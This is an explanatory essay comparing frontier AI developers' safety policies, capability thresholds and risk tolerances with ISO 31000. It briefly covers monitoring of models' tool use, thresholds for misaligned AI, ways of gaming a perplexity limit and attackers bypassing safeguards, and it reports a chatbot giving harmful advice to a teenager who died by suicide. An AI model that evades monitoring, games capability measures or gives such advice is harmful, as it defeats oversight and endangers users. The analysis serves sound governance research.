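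These are good reasons to keep test methods flexible, but weaker reasons to leave the acceptable level of risk unstated. Under SaferAI's proposal, a developer could replace every test without changing its risk tolerance.

Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not need those safeguards and should prompt further testing instead. Without a stated risk tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether the change was a sensible correction or the upward creep in accepted risk that worries Campos and colleagues.

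### The policies in force in December 2026

Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 of its policy as current on a page last updated on 2 December. The latest policies from the other three companies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Policy | What triggers action | What must follow | How the company expresses acceptable risk | What the latest revision changed |
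|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Thresholds for known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | The safeguards Anthropic plans for that threshold; a public risk report every three to six months, whether or not a model crosses one | Benefits justify the risk that remains | Redefined the threshold for automated research; narrowed the group of staff who must receive unredacted reports |
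| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Cut four levels to two |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Critical capability levels, and lower "tracked" levels in certain domains | Proportionate assessment and safeguards at a tracked level; a review of the safety case before external launch at a critical level | An explicit decision that the risk is acceptable | Added tracked levels; raised security for misuse risks |
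| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | A model's contribution to named catastrophic outcomes in three areas: chemical and biological, cybersecurity, and loss of control | Tests against those outcomes, with stronger protections as ability grows; the 2025 version barred release at High and halted development at Critical | In the 2025 version, a risk no higher than "moderate" | Added loss of control |

OpenAI comes closest to stating the size of harm it wants to prevent. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition sets a severity but no maximum probability, and a risk tolerance needs both. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

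On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September, reporting that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the result. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

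A capability threshold thus contributed to expensive precautions on preliminary evidence, much as Karnofsky's buffer was meant to do. But OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down, a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the incident, OpenAI suspended many research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet. Until then, it had not monitored all training and other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its current *Preparedness Framework* and promised to revise the framework.

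*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, reports that the company's April revision added tracked capability levels, which apply when a risk becomes significant but has not reached the critical level. A developer with only one threshold might do little until a model reached it, and this earlier warning reduces that problem. Google DeepMind also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

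Meta starts from the harm and sets what the Forum calls an outcome-based threshold. The developer names an outcome it considers intolerable, describes scenarios in which someone could use a model to bring it about, and tests whether the model could uniquely enable one of them. The scenarios can stay the same while models change. This approach resembles a SaferAI risk model without the probabilities.

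The word "uniquely" makes the test depend partly on what other tools can do. A dangerous model might not qualify if a similar one were already available. This problem is part of the wider dispute about marginal risk.

Anthropic made the largest change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make known types of biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain filters, access controls and security at least as strong as its current ones. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly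 more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It still promises to delay highly capable models in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. Crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards therefore no longer triggers an automatic halt, which was the strictest part of the original if-then logic.

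### Judgements about the risk that remains

The companies' triggers mostly concern capability, but the companies also judge risk once a model reaches a trigger, and some of their procedures now resemble ISO 31000. Anthropic's risk reports are the clearest example. For each danger, Anthropic analyses what ISO calls residual risk, then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it.

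The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. The officer has some of an ISO risk owner's authority but is accountable for the whole policy. Anthropic does not have to name a separate owner for each danger.

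Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims about misaligned models in words. Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe. ISO 31000 permits such verbal judgements.

The reports lack a binding limit set in advance. Anthropic decides whether the benefits justify the risk after it has assessed both. Its industry recommendations do include an advance criterion, that attackers should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic generally expects to meet the recommendation for known types of weapon but does not guarantee that it will.

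The other companies have adopted similar steps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy from May 2026, covers risk identification, risk analysis, a "risk acceptance determination" and the allocation of responsibility. Google DeepMind's process includes an assessment of inherent risk (risk before safeguards). Google DeepMind's (2025) account of the 2025 revision describes safety case reviews that show how the company has reduced risks to manageable levels.

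A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because new abilities make them harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. If developers adopt this approach, they will need a standard for deciding when the argument is good enough, and a capability threshold does not supply one.

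### When ability is hard to measure

The developers' case is strongest when testers can set a task and watch the model attempt it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder to apply. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI could dramatically accelerate progress in AI.

The second route requires Anthropic to observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress. The baseline is the pace without significant help from AI, including the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without such help. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, together they produce a ninefold gain. Twice that rate means two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the speed-up, and the trend must seem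 likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

No test of a single model can establish all this. In notes on its policy from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had met an earlier version of the threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The company had to decide what to measure as well as how to measure it, and it clarified the definition in April and changed it again in July. Under the July version, steady progress does not meet the threshold even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

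On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, according to the company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. In August, the company had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, which METR calculated as 1.97 from the unredacted report.

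Anthropic had good reason to use a forecast, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it has already happened and safeguards may come too late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast by testing the model, and Anthropic has not published enough of its evidence for readers to assess this one. Like a risk estimate, a capability threshold for automated research therefore depends on uncertain predictions, and the most relevant information is inside the company.

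The consequences of the November determination were also unsettled, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". At this threshold, the company plans extensive logging of its AI development, ambitious security projects and more thorough tests of its models. It also requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report that covers a model over the threshold, but the determination was about the company's progress, not a particular model.

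### Perplexity as a limit on ability

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a measure that is much easier to calculate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

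Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word (or part of a word). If it assigns the words that actually follow probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

For a three-word passage with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four words. A better model assigns higher probabilities to the right words and has a lower perplexity.

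Developers can calculate perplexity without recruiting novices, hiring biologists or guessing how many criminals will use a model. If developers agreed on the passages and the method, an auditor with access to the models' probabilities could compare companies on a single scale. Perplexity also changes gradually, so developers could set a series of limits instead of waiting for a particular dangerous skill to appear.

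Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The last two objections follow from how companies train models. They first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to complete tasks such as fixing software. The second stage can make a model much more useful, or more dangerous, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A developer close to a perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more capable by shifting effort to reinforcement learning. The developer could also add training that made the model's predictions worse but left its other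 skills intact.

This would be an awkward result for OpenAI, which had paused reinforcement learning in August while it strengthened its safeguards. Perplexity also doesn't measure which abilities a model has. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in hacking skill, and a developer couldn't tell from the score which safeguards would be adequate for either. The measure might work as a first filter, the role the Forum gives to computing power, but it is less directly related to harm than a well-designed hacking test.

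### The same ability in different hands

Even an accurate test of a dangerous ability leaves out much of the risk. A model that finds software flaws could help a hospital repair its systems if only vetted security staff can use it, but it could also help criminals attack the hospital if anyone can open an account. The danger also depends on how quickly hospitals install repairs and whether they have working backups. The Forum accepts that capability thresholds used alone may miss how people will use a system after release.

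The developers answer in part that safeguards can vary even when the trigger does not. Since 2024 Anthropic has distinguished general access from internal use and access for trusted users. Under its higher level of safeguards, a publicly available system had to withstand intensive attempts to defeat its protections, while trusted users could work under access controls and monitoring. One of Anthropic's triggers also depends on context. Its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act covertly.

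When harm also depends on conditions outside a company's control, the Forum wants developers to use the threshold mainly to decide whether to assess the risk more closely or add safeguards, and to consider protections elsewhere in the supply chain. In biology, for example, advice alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because an attacker also needs materials and a laboratory. Anthropic's plans for novel weapons include recommending ways for governments to detect and respond to such threats early.

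This is a reasonable defence of capability thresholds as alarms. It works less well if the danger grows after release while the model stays the same, for example because a public health agency loses its funding. Anthropic's periodic reports or the outside indicators that Campos and colleagues recommend could reveal the change, but the developer would then be responding to a new estimate of risk and would have to decide how much risk was too much.

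## The case for using risk tolerance to set capability thresholds

A developer could use a risk tolerance to choose its capability thresholds, then base most of its decisions on those thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed this compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (June 2024). They consider a limit on risk more principled than a capability threshold, because it directly defines how much harm is too much, but harder to apply reliably.

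Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define a risk tolerance, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds. The tolerance justifies setting a threshold at one level rather than another. Campos and colleagues at SaferAI also derive capability thresholds from a tolerance, but they treat the tolerance as a ceiling and require the developer to stop if it cannot keep risk below that ceiling.

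### The roles of compute, capability and risk

Under this proposal, computing power is only a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can tell early which models need closer study. The EU's AI Act uses such a filter, set at 10²⁵ calculations, to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks.

Capability thresholds determine when a developer needs more safeguards and whether it can go ahead with a model. A risk tolerance provides the justification for these thresholds that company policies often lack. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic's policy at the time did not explain how the company had defined its thresholds. Anthropic had written that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and instead kept a list of worrying weapons-related capabilities, which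 it shared with selected organisations. A risk tolerance would have given Anthropic a maximum acceptable level of risk on which to base a threshold, though the uncertainty would have remained.

### Direct and indirect use

Koessler and colleagues give an example of a risk tolerance for cybercrime, in which a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. For example, a developer could set the damage at $1 billion and the maximum increase at two percentage points a year.

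To use this tolerance directly, the developer estimates the increase shortly before release, with the planned safeguards in place, and compares it with the limit. If the estimate is three points, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release.

To use risk tolerance indirectly, the developer starts much earlier, with a risk model that links an AI system's capabilities to the harm they could cause. The figures below are invented, and the test is a simulated cyberattack with 30 steps.

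| Steps the model can complete | Estimated increase in the yearly chance of $1 billion in damage, without safeguards |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 percentage points |
| 20 | 1 percentage point |
| 25 | 2 percentage points |
| 30 | 5 percentage points |

The estimated risk reaches the limit at 25 steps, so the developer sets its capability threshold there, or at 20 if it wants a margin for error. It then works out the necessary safeguards, which for a model that can complete all 30 steps must cut the increase in risk from five points to two, a reduction of 60%. Staff can then compare test scores with the threshold instead of estimating the chance of an attack for every release.

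Indirect use still requires a risk estimate, but the developer makes it once, in advance, when it has more time to consult outside experts. However, any mistake in the estimate affects every later decision.

Converting between risk and capability thresholds is also difficult. At a workshop that the OECD held with the UK's AI Security Institute, several participants said this difficulty can make the thresholds less valid. Developers and governments had set thresholds in different ways, partly because they were unsure how to model the risks.

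### A trial on cyberattacks and biological weapons

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried the indirect method on cyberattacks. They estimated how much damage a model would add if anyone could use it through a public service. Their central estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was about $68 billion a year. They compared this with a $1 billion figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risk, although the law applies that figure to a single incident, not a yearly total.

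On these figures, the developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would produce. Anterola and colleagues treat that as a target for auditors to check, because nobody has shown that existing controls on trusted customers achieve it. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and they are confident only that public access exceeds the $1 billion reference, which holds across the whole range of estimates they considered for existing cybercrime.

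They then proposed a minimum threshold that every company could share. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the number of attempts and the amount of text the model could process, because models do better with a larger allowance. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed it in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in results from that month and six of ten in a later evaluation.

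However, Anterola and colleagues did not derive this threshold from the $1 billion figure. They chose the point at which models first completed the whole attack, partly because people would find it harder to dispute than a particular success rate, and they write that the threshold would stand even if the damage estimates changed. Indirect use is supposed to determine where the threshold goes, but here the damage estimate only explains why the ability matters.

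The test may also be a poor match for the estimated damage. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, which do not require a 32-step intrusion. A developer that worked backwards from total damage might choose a different test and a lower threshold. But Anterola and colleagues attribute the large share from common crimes to how they built the model, so that share is weak evidence for any particular alternative.

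For biological weapons, researchers divided an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and found too little evidence to set a threshold. Existing tests mostly cover knowledge and planning, and there are no agreed AI tests for some of the later, more physical stages, where the potential consequences are greatest. The exercise did at least identify which tests researchers need to develop.

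The trial also showed a difference between company policies. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for cybersecurity and introduced the safeguards its policy required. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A company that based its thresholds on a tolerance for economic damage would have found it hard to leave out cyberattacks.

### Five arguments for stating a tolerance

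Koessler and colleagues offer five reasons to define a risk tolerance even if a company bases its decisions mainly on capability thresholds. One is that a tolerance brings those decisions closer to what society cares about. People outside a company can have a view on how many deaths or how much damage is tolerable, but few have a view on how many steps of a simulated attack a model should complete. However, if a company chooses a lenient tolerance for commercial reasons, thresholds based on it will reflect the company's interests.

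Using risk tolerance to set thresholds also helps a company spend money on safety more consistently. Suppose $10 million would buy either a safeguard that prevents $20 million a year in expected damage from one type of attack, or a safeguard that prevents $80 million a year from another. If the AI capabilities that enable these attacks are both labelled "High", the company may not notice the difference. It can see the difference if it estimates the harm from both attacks in the same unit.

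However, a tolerance alone would not direct the money to the better safeguard. If both risks are already below their limits, the tolerance does not require the company to reduce either one further. The company would need an additional rule, such as the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires it to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would grossly outweigh the benefit.

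The third argument is that companies are more likely to act on risk estimates if they have a limit to compare them with. Without one, managers can read that a model adds three percentage points to the chance of a disaster and still release it. If the limit is two points, they have to explain why they are exceeding it. A limit also gives staff an incentive to produce estimates just below it, so this benefit depends on someone independent checking their work.

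Koessler and colleagues also expect a limit set in advance to reduce rationalisation after the fact. A company that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. But a capability threshold is also set in advance, and a motivated company can adjust more assumptions in a risk estimate. It could keep the two-point limit and assume fewer criminals, less damage per attack or better safeguards. Indirect use offers more protection because the company builds the risk model before it knows how the new AI model will score, and changing the assumptions afterwards would be easier to notice.

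The last argument is that a risk tolerance limits risk without committing a company to particular safeguards too early. If a policy requires a specific filter at a given capability level, the company may have to keep that filter after someone invents a better one. Anthropic's experience supports this argument. In 2026 it dropped its lists of required controls for future models because they had proved too rigid.

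Indirect use can reintroduce the problem because it ties safeguards to a capability threshold. In the example above, the developer could avoid this by requiring any combination of measures that cuts the added risk by 60%, but that requirement would be harder to check than one that names the filter.

### Informing a decision without determining it

Koessler and colleagues want risk tolerances to inform decisions about a model, not determine them, because current risk estimates are too unreliable to support a strict rule. A company could still attach milder consequences to an estimate above the limit, such as having to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests before release.

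These milder triggers suit uncertain estimates because a false alarm does less harm. Suppose experts think a model will probably add 1.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6. If a strict rule banned release above two points, the company would have to decide whether to apply it to the best guess or the upper figure. With milder triggers, the company could use both. An upper figure above two points would require more tests, and a best guess above two would go to the board.

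Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that experts broadly shared this preference. They surveyed 166 people from government, business, academia and civil society in autumn 2024, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about risk tolerances | Average score |
|---|---|
| If a system exceeds one, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
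| They should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| They should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding one should lead to a strict decision, such as no deployment | 0.00 |

The respondents preferred using a tolerance directly, as one consideration among several, to using it indirectly to set capability thresholds. This is somewhat at odds with Koessler and colleagues, who put more weight on indirect use. Private-sector respondents were especially doubtful, averaging −0.08 on a similar statement that companies should base capability thresholds on risk tolerances, while everyone else averaged 0.70. But only about a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector, and Schuett and colleagues warn that some respondents may have found the wording about setting capability thresholds ambiguous.

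One could object that a limit that only informs decisions does not bind anyone. A company could exceed its tolerance, notify the board, run another test and release the model unchanged. A template policy from METR shows how little a tolerance might affect decisions in practice. The template defines an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks by what a model can do on its own. It lists the scale and probability of harm as considerations, alongside model tests, threat analysis and safety margins, so a reader of such a policy could not tell how much difference the probability had made.

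The firmer commitment in Koessler and colleagues' proposal is the capability threshold. If a model crosses it and the safeguards are missing, the company should not proceed, whatever its latest risk estimate. Relying on the threshold was reasonable in 2024, when the leading policies required a pause in those circumstances. It is less convincing now that Anthropic has replaced its automatic halt with narrower promises. If a company's risk tolerance only informed decisions and its capability threshold only prompted a review, the company would have no binding limit.

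An outside rule can make the arrangement firmer. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets companies choose the level of risk they find acceptable but requires them to define measurable capability tiers in advance, so they cannot relax their standards just before a release. They are supposed to release a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable.

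Koessler and colleagues would give risk tolerances an increasingly direct role if risk estimates became more reliable. Companies would need a way to tell whether the estimates had improved. They could check whether independent teams reach similar figures for the same model, or whether earlier estimates matched later incidents. Anterola and colleagues' dollar figures could not yet pass such a test because they rest largely on the team's own assumptions.

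### Risk tiers

A year after the GovAI proposal, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) developed the idea into a system with several levels. The memo came out of an expert meeting organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its co-authors include Schuett and several people from SaferAI, so it brings together supporters of the compromise and supporters of a strict tolerance.

A risk tier is a category of expected harm with a planned response. A developer might sort its systems into "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable" tiers, and decide beforehand which safeguards each tier requires. The tier depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. In one of the memo's examples, an 85% chance of a fairly minor harm or a 1% chance of a serious one might be acceptable, but a 95% chance of the minor harm or a 5% chance of the serious one might be unacceptable.

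Caputo and colleagues want developers to define tiers by numerical estimates wherever they can. They consider cybersecurity the best candidate, because people already report many attacks and smaller AI-related incidents will probably come before larger ones. If numbers are too uncertain or do not suit the harm, developers should describe representative scenarios. The top tier would be the full scenario, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. Developers should use capability tiers only if they cannot define scenarios either.

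This order of preference differs from Koessler and colleagues' advice to decide mainly by capability. The two approaches differ less in practice, because Caputo and colleagues expect capability tests to remain the starting point for assessing risk. They want developers to combine the test results with information about who might misuse a model and how easily those people could defeat its safeguards. Governments may have to supply some of this information, since AI companies are poorly placed to gather intelligence on groups such as terrorists.

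Each tier should have a safety buffer to allow for errors, so that a system just below a boundary goes into the higher tier. The buffer should be wider where measurement is poor and in the more dangerous tiers. For example, if the "dangerous" tier began at a 2% yearly chance of a certain disaster and the buffer were half a percentage point, a system with an estimated chance of 1.6% would count as dangerous.

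The developer would forecast a system's tier before training and check it repeatedly afterwards, much as in SaferAI's framework. A released model could move up a tier if, for instance, someone published a new way to defeat its safeguards.

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to connect tiers with safeguards. Under a risk budget, the developer may choose any measures that bring the risk down to an acceptable level, which rewards it for finding cheaper or better ones. Under the other approach, a regulator could require particular measures in each tier, whatever they cost. This gives up the flexibility that Koessler and colleagues value, but it might be safer while nobody can reliably measure how much each safeguard helps, or if the regulator does not trust companies to weigh cost against risk.

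The memo is stricter than the 2024 proposal on the highest tier. If safeguards cannot reduce a system's risk to an acceptable level, the developer should not deploy it. Caputo and colleagues add that attackers can currently remove or bypass safeguards, so an extremely capable system might belong in the unacceptable tier whatever protections it has.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung do not appear to have revised their paper, and GovAI still presents it with the original summary. Schuett's name on the Oxford memo suggests he has moved somewhat towards numerical estimates, though a 15-author memo reporting on a meeting is weak evidence of any one person's view. Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the EU code, which requires companies to decide in advance what risk they will accept but lets them express it in terms of capabilities. This is close to the 2024 compromise,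 but adds an obligation to act on the result.

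## The case that ISO 31000 suits general-purpose models badly

Neither SaferAI nor GovAI suggests that developers should simply adopt ISO 31000, and it is arguably the wrong template altogether. ISO wrote it for organisations managing their own risks, so a developer could follow it carefully and still leave other people in danger.

### Risks to the company and risks to everyone else

ISO 31000 is written for people who "create and protect value in organizations" (ISO, 2018), and ISO's public summary describes it as guidance on risk that organisations face. This focus on the organisation's own risk causes few problems when the organisation bears most of the harm. A company has good reason to prevent a fire in its warehouse, for example, because the fire would mainly hurt the company. But if a model helps someone build a weapon, the harm falls mostly on people who have no connection with the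 model's developer.

Suppose a company worth $2 billion releases a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing $50 billion in damage to others. The public's expected loss is $500 million a year. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $20 million a year. If the model earns $100 million a year, the release looks profitable to the company even though the expected damage is five times those earnings.

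A company can easily adopt this point of view under IEC 31010, a related standard on risk assessment techniques. As Ziosi and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey, one of its methods for setting risk criteria is "risk bearing capacity", the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. By that measure a richer developer may take more risk, even though its wealth does not make an attack less deadly. The standard also describes ALARP, which suits public safety better, but an organisation may choose either method.

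*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, finds the same problem in AI standards generally. It concludes that international work on AI standards tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, which it describes as fundamentally different from addressing the risks that AI poses to individuals.

Some specialists disliked ISO 31000's definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives long before anyone applied it to frontier AI. Aven and Aven (2011), in *On how to understand and express enterprise risk*, questioned whether the concept of risk should rest on meeting defined objectives. Under ISO 31000's definition, harm that affects none of an organisation's objectives is not a risk. A developer whose objectives covered only revenue and reputation would count an attack on strangers as a risk only if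 it expected to lose money or suffer bad publicity.

Two of ISO's options for treating risk, sharing it and retaining it, show the difference. If the developer in the example buys $1 billion of insurance, it has shared its risk, and victims might receive more compensation. But unless the insurer requires better safeguards before selling the policy, an attack is just as likely and would kill as many people. A developer can also retain a risk by informed decision, but the people who would suffer the harm may not know that anyone has made that decision.

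For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues use the term "risk mitigation" instead of "risk treatment" in the 2026 survey. They count only measures that make harm less likely or less severe, and exclude transferring or accepting risk. A developer that follows their process still has to accept whatever risk remains when it releases a model, but it cannot count that acceptance as mitigation.

### A model without a fixed use

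The first step in ISO 31000 is to define scope and context, and standards writers who apply it to a product usually include the product's intended use. The maker of an infusion pump knows that nurses will use it to deliver drugs to patients, and can work out what might go wrong from there. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable description to start from, because one customer uses the model to write software and another to discuss a bereavement. Ziosi and colleagues concluded in their 2025 comparison that it remains uncertain how developers should establish scope and context for such models.

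The later steps are less effective as a result. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a common technique in the chemical industry, a team considers how each part of a process might depart from its design. The team combines guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" with quantities such as flow or pressure, so "more pressure" might lead it to consider a burst pipe. This works because engineers know what the pressure should be. For most of the tasks people give a general-purpose model, nobody has written down a correct result to compare the output with.

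Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers are adapting these techniques to start from a model's abilities, knowledge and access to tools instead of its purpose. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, though, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone might misuse their systems.

Some harms also become visible only over many uses. The survey describes a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times over several months, in many separate chats. A developer that tested only short conversations could easily have missed the pattern.

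The lack of a single intended use for general-purpose models is a serious difficulty for ISO 31000, but less so than for standards written for particular products. Under ISO 31000, an organisation can define its scope as an activity, such as training and releasing its next model, without naming one intended use. The guideline gives little help with the thousands of uses that follow, but an organisation can apply it without a complete list of them.

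### One model, several companies

ISO 31000 concerns one organisation at a time, whereas several organisations may shape what a model does. Suppose a developer trains a model, a software firm fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task) to answer patients' questions, and a hospital puts it on its website. The fine-tuning accidentally makes the model less likely to refuse unsafe requests, and a patient receives dangerous advice. The developer knows how it trained the original model but has never seen the hospital's version, and the hospital, which knows its patients, cannot inspect the training. The software firm may have tested only whether the model's answers were medically accurate.

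Even if each company appointed a risk owner, no owner would have authority over the whole chain. The developer has even less control if it has published the model's weights, since it cannot withdraw the copies that other people have downloaded.

ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work, offers some help by suggesting that each organisation determine its role, such as producer, provider or customer. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI blurs these roles. Microsoft and Google each produce models and provide services based on them, and a customer that fine-tunes a model becomes something like a producer. No standard way exists to list the components that an AI system depends on, or to divide responsibility where one company's work meets another's. One proposal is an "AI bill of materials", similar to the ingredients list on a food packet.

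When people can reach a model only through its developer's own service, the developer controls access, filters and monitoring, so it is not hard to identify a risk owner for severe misuse. Responsibility is much harder to assign for harms that arise in a particular application, or for models with published weights.

### General advice and slow revision

ISO 31000 contains no tests or triggers specific to AI, so a developer cannot learn from it which hacking test to run, how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, or which result should prevent a release. Critics in other fields have also complained about its lack of detail. According to Defsec's *ISO 31000:2018 must be reformed! Risk and resilience experts make the case* (2024), the generic guidance has become a weakness, and unproven claims about its wide applicability have led people to adopt it for purposes it does not suit. ISO could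 reasonably answer that guidance for every industry has to leave such details to more specialised documents.

Those documents take years to write. The European Commission formally requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023. A draft on risk management went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives the standard's planned publication date as March 2027, nearly four years after the request.

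ISO reviews its standards about every five years. It confirmed the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its first safety policy, and received a proposal to revise the standard that November. Anthropic has since revised its policy eight times, while ISO has not yet published a new edition.

The slow pace would matter more if ISO 31000 contained details that quickly go out of date, such as specific hacking tests.

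### What standards and company policies lack

In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, its AI companion and several safety standards. They chose these companies because their policies were among the oldest and most established, and did not rank them by quality. The table gives the main findings at each stage.

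| Stage | What most policies lacked | Useful features of some policies | What the comparison recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A commitment to provide enough staff and money | Incident reporting and stress-testing by outsiders | Separate managing risk from overseeing it; protect people who report problems |
| Risk criteria | Reasons for choosing each threshold | Concrete thresholds for particular dangers | Link thresholds to likelihood and severity, and make levels comparable |
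| Identification | A stated definition of risk and an account of what the company does not know | Scenarios of how attackers might use a model | Explain how the company finds both known and new risks |
| Analysis | A way to turn test results into a level of risk | Early signs that trigger deeper testing | Combine several methods and assess existing safeguards |
| Evaluation | Details of how the company compares evidence with thresholds | Results tied to decisions such as stopping development | Set out the options beforehand and record who decides |
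| Treatment | Plans for putting safeguards in place | Safeguards designed for AI, such as staged release | Justify the safeguards and assess the risk that remains |

Surprisingly, neither ISO 31000 nor its AI companion explicitly covers reporting serious incidents, and neither does the main guide to writing safety standards. Microsoft and Anthropic included incident reporting in their policies.

The policies were often vague about what a test was for. Several companies described red-teaming both as a way to discover new risks and as a way to check safeguards. These are different tasks, and a tester who spends a week trying to defeat a filter on questions about weapons is unlikely to discover that the model can manipulate its users.

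Developers also took shortcuts by basing their testing partly on comparisons with other models. Meta used comparable models to help decide which tests to run, and Anthropic tested more fully when a model was notably more capable than earlier ones. The medical device standard lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after a systematic study of how the differences could affect safety. It was unclear whether AI developers carried out any equivalent study.

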